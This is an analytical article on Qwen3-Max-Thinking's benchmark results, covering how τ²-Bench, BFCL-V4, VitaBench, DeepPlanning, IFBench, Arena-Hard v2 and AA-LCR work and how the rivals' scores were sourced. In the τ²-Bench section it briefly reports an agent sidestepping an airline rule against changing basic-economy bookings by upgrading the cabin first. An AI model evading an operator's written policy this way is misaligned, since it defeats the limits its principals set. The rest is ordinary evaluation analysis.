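Its lead on HLE with tools was also short-lived, since Kimi K2.5 scored 50.2 in the same table.

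### Customer service

τ²-Bench, which the January table lists as Tau² Bench, puts the model in the role of a customer-service agent. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, created it at the software company Sierra and the University of Toronto. Tau stands for "tool-agent-user". A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a company's written policy while it talks to the customer and changes records in a database.

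The test has 115 cases in retail, 50 at an airline and 114 at a phone company. In the retail and airline cases, only the agent can change anything. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the agent passes these cases if it gives the customer all the necessary information and leaves the database in the correct state. An agent that explains the refund rules but refunds the wrong order fails.

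The phone cases are different because the customer also has tools. Suppose a customer's mobile data has stopped working because the phone is in airplane mode and roaming is off. The agent can turn on roaming in the company's system, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. The agent has to ask what the phone's status bar shows, work out the problem and give the right instruction. A program then checks whether the connection works. Some customers are harder to help, such as a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms and shares information only when asked.

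The models of early 2025 had difficulty guiding someone else. When Barres and colleagues let the agent operate the phone itself instead, the success rate rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 points for o4-mini, another OpenAI model.

In the January table, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 85.7, Gemini 3 Pro 85.4, Qwen3-Max-Thinking 82.1, GPT-5.2 80.9 and DeepSeek V3.2 80.3. If all cases count equally, Qwen3-Max-Thinking resolves about ten fewer cases than Claude Opus 4.5 and about three more than GPT-5.2.

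Some failures are caused by the test rather than the agent. Barres and colleagues reviewed conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer, and found that its mistakes made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail conversations and 6% of phone company conversations. At those rates, about one case in ten would be impossible to pass, although the rates probably vary with the model that plays the customer. OpenAI reported 98.7% for GPT-5.2 on the phone cases, after adding a short general instruction to the agent's prompt. It left out the airline cases because it considered their answer key less reliable. Alibaba later applied corrections to the airline cases, and its February table has higher scores than its earlier table for three of the four models that appear in both.

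Newer models have mostly closed the gaps on τ²-Bench. *XYEval* (September 2026) reports 88.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89.1 for GPT-5.5 and 89.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. When *XYEval* added misleading suggestions to the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 79.2, GPT-5.5 to 68.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 65.8. Models that score almost equally on τ²-Bench can thus differ by more than ten points when they get bad advice, and the January scores don't show how Qwen3-Max-Thinking would handle it.

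According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba's later Qwen3.8-Max took first place on τ³-Banking, a newer test, with 51.3%.

### Calling functions

A language model uses other software by writing a function call, a short command with the details that the software needs. To book a restaurant table, for example, it might need to give the restaurant, the time and the number of guests. If the user hasn't mentioned a time, the model should ask for one instead of inventing it. If none of the available functions can book a table, it shouldn't call any.

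*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Shishir Patil and colleagues, describes a test of this skill. A program breaks each call into its parts and checks them, so the grader doesn't have to run thousands of different functions. Patil and colleagues found that the best models were already excellent at single calls but still had trouble with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on earlier results.

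Version 4, the one in the January table, gives most of the weight to those harder skills. EvalScope's *bfcl_v4*, a guide to running the test, lists the weights:

- Web search and memory count for 40%.
- Conversations over several turns count for 30%. In some of them, a function or a necessary detail is missing.
- Single calls count for 20%, half of it for calls based on real users' requests.
- Recognising when no function fits counts for 10%.

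Claude Opus 4.5 leads with 77.5, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 72.5, Qwen3-Max-Thinking at 67.7, GPT-5.2 at 63.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 at 61.2. The table doesn't break these scores down, but the weights allow a rough comparison. If Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 90 on single calls and on recognising when no function fits, they would need averages of about 58 and 72 on the harder parts to reach their totals. That would be a gap of about 14 points, compared with about ten overall.

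Qwen3-Max-Thinking leads on HLE with tools but is only third on BFCL-V4, which includes web search. This may be because BFCL-V4 also tests managing a memory and noticing missing details, and a model can be good at finding an expert's answer without being good at those.

### Running errands

*VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat team, 2025) simulates the services of a Chinese delivery app and is modeled on Meituan's own business. The agent has 66 tools for ordering food, booking restaurants and other local services, and arranging flights, trains and hotels.

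The agent gets no policy document, so it has to learn the rules from the tools themselves, for instance that it must look up an order before changing it. The simulated customer has several wishes, reveals them gradually and mentions some only if the agent asks. A customer may want the same meal as last time, so the agent has to check old orders. A customer may also not eat meat, which the agent has to infer from past orders or find out by asking. Many restaurants and products in the database satisfy most of the wishes, but only a few satisfy them all.

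A model judge reads the conversation in overlapping pieces and checks it against a list of requirements, such as "restaurant within 500m". The task scores zero if any requirement is missed. On one set of conversations, the judge passed 20% of attempts with the checklist and 91% without it. With the checklist, it agreed with human reviewers on 95% of tasks.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking scores 40.9, fourth behind Claude Opus 4.5 (56.3), Gemini 3 Pro (51.6) and DeepSeek V3.2 (44.1), and ahead of GPT-5.2 (38.2). Most of the underlying data was originally in Chinese, so the model's strength on Chinese exams evidently doesn't carry over to everyday tasks in the language.

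It is less clear what the 40.9 measures. Of the 400 tasks, 300 stay within one kind of service and 100 combine several. The LongCat team treats the 100 combined tasks as the main result, but *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports an average over the three kinds of service, with a different model as the customer. Alibaba attached no note to this row. In the LongCat team's tests, the original Qwen3-Max without reasoning scored 18.5 on the combined tasks and an average of 38.1 on the others, so 40.9 would be a large improvement if it covers the combined tasks but a small one if it is an average over the others.

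The rivals' scores suggest that Alibaba used the combined tasks. GPT-5, the predecessor of GPT-5.2, scored 22.8 on those and averaged 48.0 on the easier tasks. If GPT-5.2's 38.2 came from the easier tasks, it would have done much worse than GPT-5. Whichever tasks Alibaba used, the ranking holds as long as it tested all five models in the same way.

Models also succeed inconsistently on VitaBench. The best model in the original tests, OpenAI's o3, solved 61% of the combined tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 6% all four times. When the LongCat team examined 76 checklist items that Claude Opus 4.1 had missed, it blamed 62% on faulty reasoning, 21% on misuse of tools, 8% on poor conversation and 9% on the simulated customer. Poor conversation included failing to ask about an unclear request.

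### Planning trips and shopping

Qwen3-Max-Thinking has its largest deficit in the January table on DeepPlanning, a benchmark built by Alibaba's own Qwen team. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPPLANNING*, designed it to test plans whose parts depend on one another. For example, a model can choose a good hotel, restaurant and train but still produce a trip that costs too much or doesn't fit into the day.

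The benchmark has 120 travel tasks, each in both Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English. The model gets one complete request, with no simulated customer to talk to, then looks up what it needs in an offline database and delivers a plan. It may use its tools up to 400 times.

In the travel tasks, the model has to schedule a trip of two to seven days almost to the minute, with prices and a total budget. Nine tools let it look up trains, flights, hotels, attractions, restaurants and routes, mostly using real data on Chinese cities. In the shopping tasks, 15 tools let it search for products, filter them, check delivery times and apply coupons. Choosing the cheapest items doesn't always give the lowest total, because a more expensive item may qualify the buyer for a larger discount.

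Zhang and colleagues constructed each task backwards:

1. They started with a bare outline, such as two cities and a date.
2. They added personal wishes, such as a flight after 7:00.
3. They added obstacles that the model can discover only by using its tools, such as an attraction that is closed that day.
4. They adjusted the database so that exactly one best solution remained.
5. A language model turned the result into a natural request, and human experts checked it.

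A program does the scoring. It runs 21 checks on each travel plan, including checks for opening hours, overlapping activities and correct sums. The checks fall into eight groups, and a plan gets credit for a group only if it passes every check in it. The program also gives credit for meeting the customer's personal wishes, but only if the plan meets them all. The score in the January table counts only plans that pass everything.

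One of the paper's sample plans, a two-day trip from Hefei to Nanjing for three people, shows how strict this is. On the second morning, the travellers reach the Nanjing Museum at 08:37 and wait until it opens at 09:00. If a plan left out the wait but was otherwise correct, it would fail one of the eight groups because the museum would still be closed, and it would meet all the personal wishes. Its partial score, the average of the two parts, would be about 94%, but the plan would still count as a failure.

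The shopping score works the same way. A cart with five of the six correct products gets a partial score of 83% but counts as a failure.

Zhang and colleagues ran each task four times. The table shows the five models from the January table. Its last column is the average of the two "fully correct" columns.

| Model | Travel, partial score | Travel plans fully correct | Shopping, right products | Carts fully correct | Average |
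|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.8 | 35.0 | 84.8 | 54.2 | 44.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.1 | 22.7 | 80.0 | 45.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 62.8 | 13.8 | 82.6 | 43.5 | 28.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.8 | 0.7 | 78.0 | 45.8 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.2 | 0.7 | 78.8 | 42.5 | 21.6 |

In the shopping tasks, Qwen3-Max-Thinking put 82.6% of the right products in its carts, but only 43.5% of the carts (about 52 of 120) were fully correct. In the travel tasks, it passed an average of 64% of the eight groups of checks, and 61.7% of its plans met all the user's personal wishes. It passed all eight groups and met every wish in 13.8% of the requests (about 33 of 240).

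Four of the five models have similar shopping results. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is ahead of only DeepSeek V3.2 on the shopping tasks, but it trails Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro by just two or three carts. It places third overall because of the travel tasks, where Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever produced a correct plan.

GPT-5.2 seems to win by checking more. It used its tools about 224 times per travel task, compared with 73 for Claude Opus 4.5, and mostly worked step by step instead of sending many requests at once. Zhang and colleagues list it at its "high" reasoning setting, one level below the maximum, so its lead might have been larger at the top setting.

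In a review of 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, the most common problem was making the parts of a plan fit together. Hidden obstacles were another frequent cause of failure. In one kind of mistake, the model booked a flight for four people when only two seats were left.

### Did Alibaba's own test favour its model?

A company that designs a test can unintentionally favour its own model, for instance by choosing tasks that resemble the model's training data. If that happened here, it wasn't enough to put Qwen3-Max-Thinking ahead of GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. Zhang and colleagues also tested models that aren't in the January table, and two of them, GPT-5 (31.6) and Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash (28.8), also beat Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The results are more credible because Alibaba published them even though its own model trailed these competitors.

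The models write their travel plans as text, so another Alibaba model, Qwen-Plus-2507, converts the plans into a fixed format before the scoring program checks them. If it misreads a price or a time, a correct plan can fail. It might also make fewer mistakes with plans from a related model such as Qwen3-Max-Thinking, although the instructions tell every model exactly how to lay out its plan.

The shopping tasks offer a partial check, because the carts don't need this conversion. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 beat Qwen3-Max-Thinking in both shopping and travel. Gemini 3 Pro is 2.3 points ahead of it in shopping but 13.1 behind in travel. Gemini 3 Pro also did worse on travel than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 3.2% of the plans fully right.

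Gemini 3 Pro met all the personal wishes in only a quarter of its plans, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in well over half. Gemini 3 Pro may be bad at long itineraries, or a problem in converting the plans could have produced the gap. Alibaba has published the code and the tasks, so anyone could test this by converting the same plans with a model from another company.

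## How well does it follow instructions, win comparisons and read long documents?

Qwen3-Max-Thinking is good at following instructions and somewhat weaker at reasoning over long documents. It comes second on IFBench and MultiChallenge, which test whether a model does what the user asked, and fourth on AA-LCR, which tests long documents. It also has the widest lead in the January table, 8.5 points on Arena-Hard v2, where a model judge compares answers to open-ended requests. That lead is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the length and layout of an answer can sway the judge.

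| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Best rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 300 requests with strict rules | A reply that passes a program's checks | 70.9 | 75.4 (GPT-5.2) | −4.5 |
| MultiChallenge | 273 conversations | The right answer to a yes-or-no question about the reply | 63.3 | 64.2 (Gemini 3 Pro) | −0.9 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 750 open-ended requests | A reply that the judge prefers to a baseline model's | 90.2 | 81.7 (Gemini 3 Pro) | +8.5 |
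| AA-LCR | 100 questions about long documents | An answer that a model judge accepts as correct | 68.7 | 74.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) | −5.3 |

### Rules that a program can check

Each IFBench request combines an ordinary task with one or two rules about the answer's form. For *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 kinds of rule and attached them to 300 unpublished requests from chatbot users. The rules cover skills such as counting, formatting, choosing words and copying parts of the prompt. One rule, for example, requires the answer to contain two statements for every question.

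If a user asks for an explanation of the tides under that rule, a reply with six statements and three questions passes, but one with six statements and two questions fails even if it explains the tides better, because the program only counts sentences. The score also has a "loose" version, in which the program ignores an opening or closing line such as "Here is your explanation". Alibaba doesn't say whether it used the loose or the strict version.

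GPT-5.2 leads on IFBench with a score of 75.4. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scores 70.9, which means it followed about 14 fewer requests. Gemini 3 Pro is about level with Qwen3-Max-Thinking at 70.4. DeepSeek V3.2 scores 60.7, and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 58.0, having followed about 39 fewer requests than Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured almost the same score for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, 71%.

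Pyatkin and colleagues created IFBench because developers had trained their models too closely on an older test, IFEval, which has only 25 kinds of instruction. Even small models scored above 80% on IFEval, while leading models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench in 2025.

Training on rules of this kind can make a model's answers worse in other ways. The researchers used reinforcement learning to raise a small model's IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality with a model judge, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Many models write a usable recipe but break the rule, whereas models with this training tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. An older Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also tended to prioritize the rule. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's high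 score on Arena-Hard v2 suggests that its general answer quality hasn't declined in the same way.

### Conversations over several turns

In MultiChallenge, the model reads a conversation of up to ten turns and writes the next reply. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, describe four kinds of difficulty:

- keeping to an instruction from the first turn
- using a detail that the user mentioned earlier
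- going back to an earlier version of a text or plan
- staying consistent when the user contradicts an earlier reply.

In one conversation, a user asks for an Italian restaurant in Chicago and mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy. Later he asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home, without mentioning the allergy again. A reply that includes an almond cake would fail. In another conversation, the model has explained that the user must register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi. The user then says that all that's left is to choose a book, leaving out registration, and most of the leading models of the time agreed.

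The judge sees only the final reply and a question that a person wrote for that case, such as whether any of the recipes contain nuts. With these questions, its verdicts matched those of human raters about 94% of the time, compared with only 37% when it was given the full conversation and no such question.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 63.3, effectively tied with Gemini 3 Pro at 64.2 and well ahead of GPT-5.2 (57.9), Claude Opus 4.5 (54.2) and DeepSeek V3.2 (47.3). Sirdeshmukh and colleagues give the four categories equal weight, although the largest has 113 conversations and the smallest only 41. If Alibaba did the same, the 0.9-point gap to Gemini 3 Pro equals about four conversations in the largest category, or one and a half in the smallest.

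The team's choice of conversations might slightly favour Alibaba's model. The team kept only those that at least three of six models failed. The six included older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but none from Alibaba or DeepSeek. If newer models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this would put the American ones at a disadvantage. The effect is probably small, since Gemini 3 Pro came first and DeepSeek V3.2 came last.

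### What does 90.2 on Arena-Hard v2 mean?

The requests in Arena-Hard v2 come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 500 of the 750 requests are hard problems, including software engineering, mathematics and logic puzzles, and that the other 250 ask for creative writing.

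Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, set out the scoring procedure for the first version of the benchmark:

1. The tested model and a fixed baseline model both answer the request.
2. The judge works out its own answer, then compares the two and gives one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other.
3. The judge compares them again in the opposite order, in case it favours whichever answer comes first.
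4. A statistical model turns all the verdicts into a win rate against the baseline.

For example, if a user asks for a program that removes duplicate rows from a spreadsheet, both answers may work, but the judge might prefer the one that explains the code more clearly or warns about blank cells.

A model that is as good as the baseline scores 50. The baseline for version 2 appears to be o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. NeMo Skills, a toolkit for running benchmarks, uses o3-mini in its settings for the test, and Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* lists o3-mini at exactly 50.

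Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score of 90.2 means that the judge preferred its answers to the baseline's about nine times in ten. The score doesn't measure how many of its answers were correct or how often it would beat Gemini 3 Pro.

The scores allow a rough estimate of how the models would compare directly. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 90.2 means about 9.2 wins over the baseline for every loss, and Gemini 3 Pro's 81.7 means about 4.5. The Bradley–Terry statistical model, which Li and colleagues use, divides the first figure by the second to give odds of about 2.1 to 1, so Qwen3-Max-Thinking would win about 67% of comparisons with Gemini 3 Pro. The same calculation gives 69% against GPT-5.2 and 74% against Claude Opus 4.5. These estimates assume that the judge's preferences are consistent, but research that Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite found that a judge can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring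 A to C.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is probably not due to luck. Ignoring ties, Qwen3-Max-Thinking lost to the baseline on about 10% of the requests and Gemini 3 Pro on about 18%. The two models' results can therefore differ on at most 28% of the requests, or about 211, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking must have done better on at least 65% of those. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that 67 requests with differing results are usually enough to detect an advantage of that size.

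VentureBeat was wrong to treat the lead as a coding result, though. A third of the requests are for creative writing, many of the others are unrelated to software, and the judge compares answers without running any code. Claude Opus 4.5 is ahead on SWE-bench Verified, which does test the code.

### Length, style and related models

The judge was probably GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Qwen named it as the judge in a footnote to the Arena-Hard v2 results for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a model from July 2025. The Arena-Hard v2 row of the January table also has a footnote mark, but Alibaba may have changed judges since July.

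Model judges tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. Li and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, different instructions about style:

| Instruction to the model | Ordinary score | Score after correcting for style |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Answer in more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use more formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Use no formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

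Asking the same model for more detail raised its uncorrected score by 9.0 points, slightly more than Qwen3-Max-Thinking's lead over Gemini 3 Pro. The correction estimates how much an answer's length, headings, bold text and lists affect the verdicts, then removes that effect from the score. After this correction, detailed answers no longer had an advantage.

This experiment used an earlier version of the benchmark and an older judge, GPT-4-Turbo, so the effect on the January scores could be larger or smaller. It is not clear whether Alibaba corrected its scores for style. Without the correction, a model that writes long, neatly organised answers could score several points higher than an equally helpful model that writes brief ones.

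A judge may also favour models from its own family. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did, and Anthropic's lower. They reduced the bias by combining its verdicts with those of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. If GPT-4.1 has the same bias, that could explain part of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's lead over Claude Opus 4.5, but not its 9.6-point lead over GPT-5.2, because the bias would have helped GPT-5.2.

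Alibaba's models have done unusually well on this test for some time. The July 2025 model scored 79.2, 13 points ahead of the best rival in its table, Kimi K2. Aigazine's *Alibaba's Qwen3 Models Set New Benchmark Records* gives 86.1 for a non-reasoning preview of Qwen3-Max, 20 points ahead of Kimi K2.

The July model's 79.2 is also higher than Claude Opus 4.5's 76.7 in the January table, though the two scores are comparable only if Alibaba kept the same judge and baseline. Yet the July model doesn't use reasoning and is clearly weaker on tests with an answer key. It scored 77.5 on GPQA to Claude Opus 4.5's 87.0, and 83.0 on MMLU-Pro to Claude's 89.5. Alibaba's models may be much better at open-ended requests than at anything else, but it seems likelier that their style suits the judge, and both could be partly true. Developers often train models on feedback from other models, which could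 teach a model to write in a way that judges score highly, but Alibaba hasn't published enough about its training to confirm that this happened.

### What did human voters prefer?

An earlier version of the model had no such lead in human votes. McGuinness reports in *Qwen Goes to the Max* that Qwen3-Max-Instruct, the September 2025 version without reasoning, scored 1430 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). That was about level with GPT-5 and behind Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, at 1454. On the site's scale, a model rated 24 points below another wins about 47% of their comparisons.

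The judge gave the Qwen3-Max preview 86.1 and Claude Opus 4 without reasoning 51.5. By the calculation above, those scores predict that the Qwen model would win about 85% of their comparisons, far more than 47%. The 47% figure is for Claude Opus 4.1, a slightly later release, but that is unlikely to account for the difference.

These votes were for a model without reasoning, so voters might rate Qwen3-Max-Thinking higher. Still, the votes suggest that a large lead on Arena-Hard v2 can shrink or disappear when people pick the winner.

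Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar mismatch across 22 models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and o3-mini as the baseline, Arena-Hard v2 ranked about 74% of model pairs in the same order as human voters did. Choosing at random would give 50%. In 2024, the figure for the original benchmark was about 90%, with a different judge and older models.

Part of the problem is the choice of baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that it mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Very strong and very weak baselines produced the least reliable rankings, because nearly every model loses to a very strong baseline and beats a very weak one. o3-mini was one of the better baselines for the 22 models they tested, but it is now weak compared with the models in the January table, four of which beat it more than three-quarters of the time. For a handful of models, comparing their answers directly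 with each other would be more informative. Alibaba dropped Arena-Hard v2 from its February table.

### Reasoning over long documents

AA-LCR (Artificial Analysis Long Context Reasoning) has 100 questions, which Artificial Analysis (2025) designed so that a model has to combine information from several documents. Mercor's *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR)* lists 234 documents in 30 sets. A set averages about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 English words. Artificial Analysis says its staff and more than a dozen undergraduates wrote and checked the questions.

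Suppose a set contains a company's annual reports, and the question is which division's profit margin grew most over three years. If no report states the answer, the model has to find each division's sales and profits in several reports, calculate the margins and compare them. According to EvalScope's *AA-LCR*, a model judge then decides whether the answer is correct.

Claude Opus 4.5 leads with 74.0, followed by GPT-5.2 at 72.7, Gemini 3 Pro at 70.7, Qwen3-Max-Thinking at 68.7 and DeepSeek V3.2 at 65.0. All five scores fit an average of three runs of 100 questions, whereas a single run would give only whole numbers. Qwen3-Max-Thinking answered about five fewer questions correctly per run than Claude Opus 4.5 and about two fewer than Gemini 3 Pro.

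The deficit probably comes from difficulty finding the relevant facts and combining them. Lack of space doesn't explain it, because the model's context window is more than twice the size of an average document set. Artificial Analysis found that simpler tests, which only require a model to retrieve a fact from a long text, greatly overestimate how well it can use such a text.

Alibaba has also made little progress on this test. When AA-LCR came out in August 2025, the reasoning version of the much smaller Qwen3-235B scored 67%, third behind OpenAI's o3 at 69% and xAI's Grok 4 at 68%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking improved on that by less than two questions, although it beat an earlier Qwen3-235B by 30 points on IMO-AnswerBench. Other developers have since scored well above both Qwen models, and by August 2026 the highest score on Mercor's leaderboard was 82.8%.

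## Can the gaps between the columns be trusted?

The January table allows 54 comparisons between Qwen3-Max-Thinking and the three American models. Only 16 show a gap too large for chance or known differences in testing to explain.

Two equally good models can get different scores because they were tested under different conditions, or by luck, if a benchmark happens to contain more questions that suit one of them. Tracing the rivals' scores to their sources shows some of the differences in conditions, and the number of questions in each benchmark shows how much luck could matter.

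### Where do the rivals' scores come from?

The table has 73 scores for the four rivals. Alibaba doesn't say where it got them, but 31 match figures published elsewhere.

OpenAI and Alibaba reported the same scores for GPT-5.2 on GPQA (92.4), SWE-bench Verified (80.0), HMMT Feb 25 (99.4) and HLE with tools (45.5). On HLE without tools, OpenAI reported 34.5 and Alibaba reported 35.5. OpenAI ran these tests in a research environment and warns that the public version of ChatGPT may answer slightly differently.

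Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document about the model's tests and safety, gives the same scores as Alibaba on GPQA (87.0) and SWE-bench Verified (80.9). Anthropic shows the HLE results in a chart but not in its main results table, so Alibaba's figures of 30.8 and 43.2 are harder to confirm.

Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 3 Pro matches the January table on all five benchmarks that both include. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report, matches it on nine of the ten shared benchmarks. The exception is LiveCodeBench, where DeepSeek reported 83.3 for its model and Alibaba reported 80.8.

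Alibaba also seems to have taken some of Gemini's scores from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's report lists Gemini 3 Pro at 90.7 on LiveCodeBench, 97.5 and 93.3 on the two HMMT contests, and 83.3 on IMO-AnswerBench. All four numbers are in the January table, and Google's page includes none of these tests. On MMLU-Pro, however, DeepSeek lists Gemini at 90.1, while Alibaba lists it at 89.8, the score Artificial Analysis measured. Alibaba's 89.5 for Claude also matches that firm's result.

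The next table shows who published the same score as Alibaba. It leaves out the eight benchmarks where no rival's score has a match.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | No match | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis | DeepSeek |
| GPQA | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | DeepSeek |
| HLE | OpenAI has 34.5, not 35.5 | Chart only | Google | DeepSeek |
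| LiveCodeBench v6 | No match | No match | DeepSeek | DeepSeek has 83.3, not 80.8 |
| HMMT Feb 25 | OpenAI | Empty cell | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| HMMT Nov 25 | Empty cell | Empty cell | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| IMO-AnswerBench | No match | No match | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | DeepSeek |
| HLE with tools | OpenAI | Chart only | Google | DeepSeek |
| τ²-Bench | Fits OpenAI's partial results | Anthropic, after averaging | Google | DeepSeek |
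| DeepPlanning | Qwen team | Qwen team | Qwen team | Qwen team |

The empty cells also suggest that Alibaba copied published scores. OpenAI published a score for the February HMMT contest but not for November, and Anthropic published neither. Those three missing scores match the three cells Alibaba left blank. If Alibaba had tested every model on both contests itself, it could have filled them.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking's first place on HMMT Nov 25 therefore comes from comparing Alibaba's test of its own model with what is most likely DeepSeek's test of Gemini.

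There is no sign that Alibaba systematically understated its rivals' scores. In the two mismatches, Alibaba reports a higher HLE score for GPT-5.2 than OpenAI does, which makes Qwen3-Max-Thinking look worse, and a lower LiveCodeBench score for DeepSeek V3.2 than DeepSeek does, which makes Qwen3-Max-Thinking look better.

Another 37 scores have no match in any of these publications. They include every rival's score on MMLU-Redux, C-Eval, IFBench, MultiChallenge, Arena-Hard v2, BFCL-V4, VitaBench and AA-LCR. Alibaba may have run many of these tests itself. That would make the comparison fairer in one way, since all five models would have had the same prompts and grader. But developers know how to get the best out of their own model, and may not put as much effort into a competitor's.

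### The missing footnotes

Six rows of the January table have footnote numbers: HLE, HLE with tools, Arena-Hard v2, τ²-Bench, BFCL-V4 and DeepPlanning. Alibaba Cloud's copy of the launch post includes these numbers but not the footnotes they refer to.

For some of the rows where details matter most, a note could have explained whether the HLE scores cover questions with images, which search engine the models used, which model judged Arena-Hard v2, and how Alibaba combined the parts of τ²-Bench and BFCL-V4. Alibaba published notes with its February table, but it had changed the τ²-Bench cases by then, so those notes can't be relied on to explain the January results.

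The GPT-5.2 column probably combines results from two reasoning settings. OpenAI ran the model at "xhigh" for its own results, four of which are in the January table. But the DeepPlanning score matches the one in the Qwen team's paper, where GPT-5.2 ran at "high", one level lower.

### How τ²-Bench became a single number

OpenAI and Anthropic report separate τ²-Bench scores for different kinds of cases, while Alibaba gives one figure per model. That figure appears to be a plain average of the retail, airline and phone-company scores.

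Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 88.9 on retail cases, 70.1 on airline cases and 98.2 on phone cases. These average 85.7, the figure in the January table. DeepSeek says it also averages its three scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 82.0 on retail and 98.7 on phone cases but gave no airline score. To average 80.9, GPT-5.2 would have needed about 62.0 on airline cases, which is plausible because DeepSeek V3.2 scored 63.8 on them. If every case counted equally instead, GPT-5.2's airline score would have to be about 38, which is much less plausible.

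A plain average gives the 50 airline cases as much weight as the 115 retail cases, although the airline answer key is the least reliable. Airline policy in the test forbids changes to basic-economy bookings, and the correct response in the answer key is to refuse them. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin, where changes are allowed, and then moved the flight. The grader counted this as a failure.

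Anthropic advises against using τ²-Bench's airline cases to compare models. It also wrote a corrected version, on which Claude scored 87.8 instead of 70.1. That score would raise Claude's τ²-Bench average by 5.9 points, to 91.6. The increase is larger than any τ²-Bench gap between Qwen3-Max-Thinking and its rivals.

The simulated customers and the instructions differed too. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 play the customer and gave the agent extra instructions to avoid its usual mistakes. DeepSeek used its own model as the customer. OpenAI added a short instruction for the phone cases. A lead of one point over GPT-5.2, or a deficit of three or four points against Claude and Gemini, could easily come from these choices.

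### How far can the conditions move an HLE score?

HLE is a good example because several developers have published results for the same model under different conditions.

| What changed | Models | Scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, or text questions only | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 and 37.7 | 0.2 |
| HLE's official prompt, or DeepSeek's own | DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.9 and 25.1 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary mode, or the costlier Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 and 41.0 | 3.5 |
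| Ordinary version, or one that reasons longer | DeepSeek V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | 25.1 and 30.6 | 5.5 |

Qwen3-Max-Thinking reads only text, so it can't attempt HLE's image questions. *First-step Evaluation Report* counts 2,158 text-only questions among the exam's 2,500. If Alibaba had marked the image questions wrong, a score of 30.2 on the full exam would mean about 35 on the text questions. In the later rerun by Alibaba's staff, the model scored 30.0 on the text questions alone, so the 30.2 is almost certainly a text-only score.

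DeepSeek's 25.1 is also text-only, whereas Gemini's 37.5 covers the full exam. Leaving out the image questions makes almost no difference to Gemini's score, but it could explain the extra point for GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 scored 35.5 on the text questions and about 28 on the image questions, its full-exam score would be the 34.5 that OpenAI reported. Alibaba may also have rerun the test or used another grader.

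The grader can affect a score as much as the prompt. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade HLE answers, while Scale AI uses o3-mini. On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, GPT-5's score rose from 70.1 to 72.9 when Anthropic regraded the same answers with new grading instructions.

Longer reasoning has a larger effect. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes two versions of the model. DeepSeek trained the ordinary version to keep its reasoning short, to save time and money, and let the Speciale version write much more. On HLE, Speciale uses about 35,000 tokens per question, compared with 21,000 for the ordinary version. Alibaba lists only the ordinary version.

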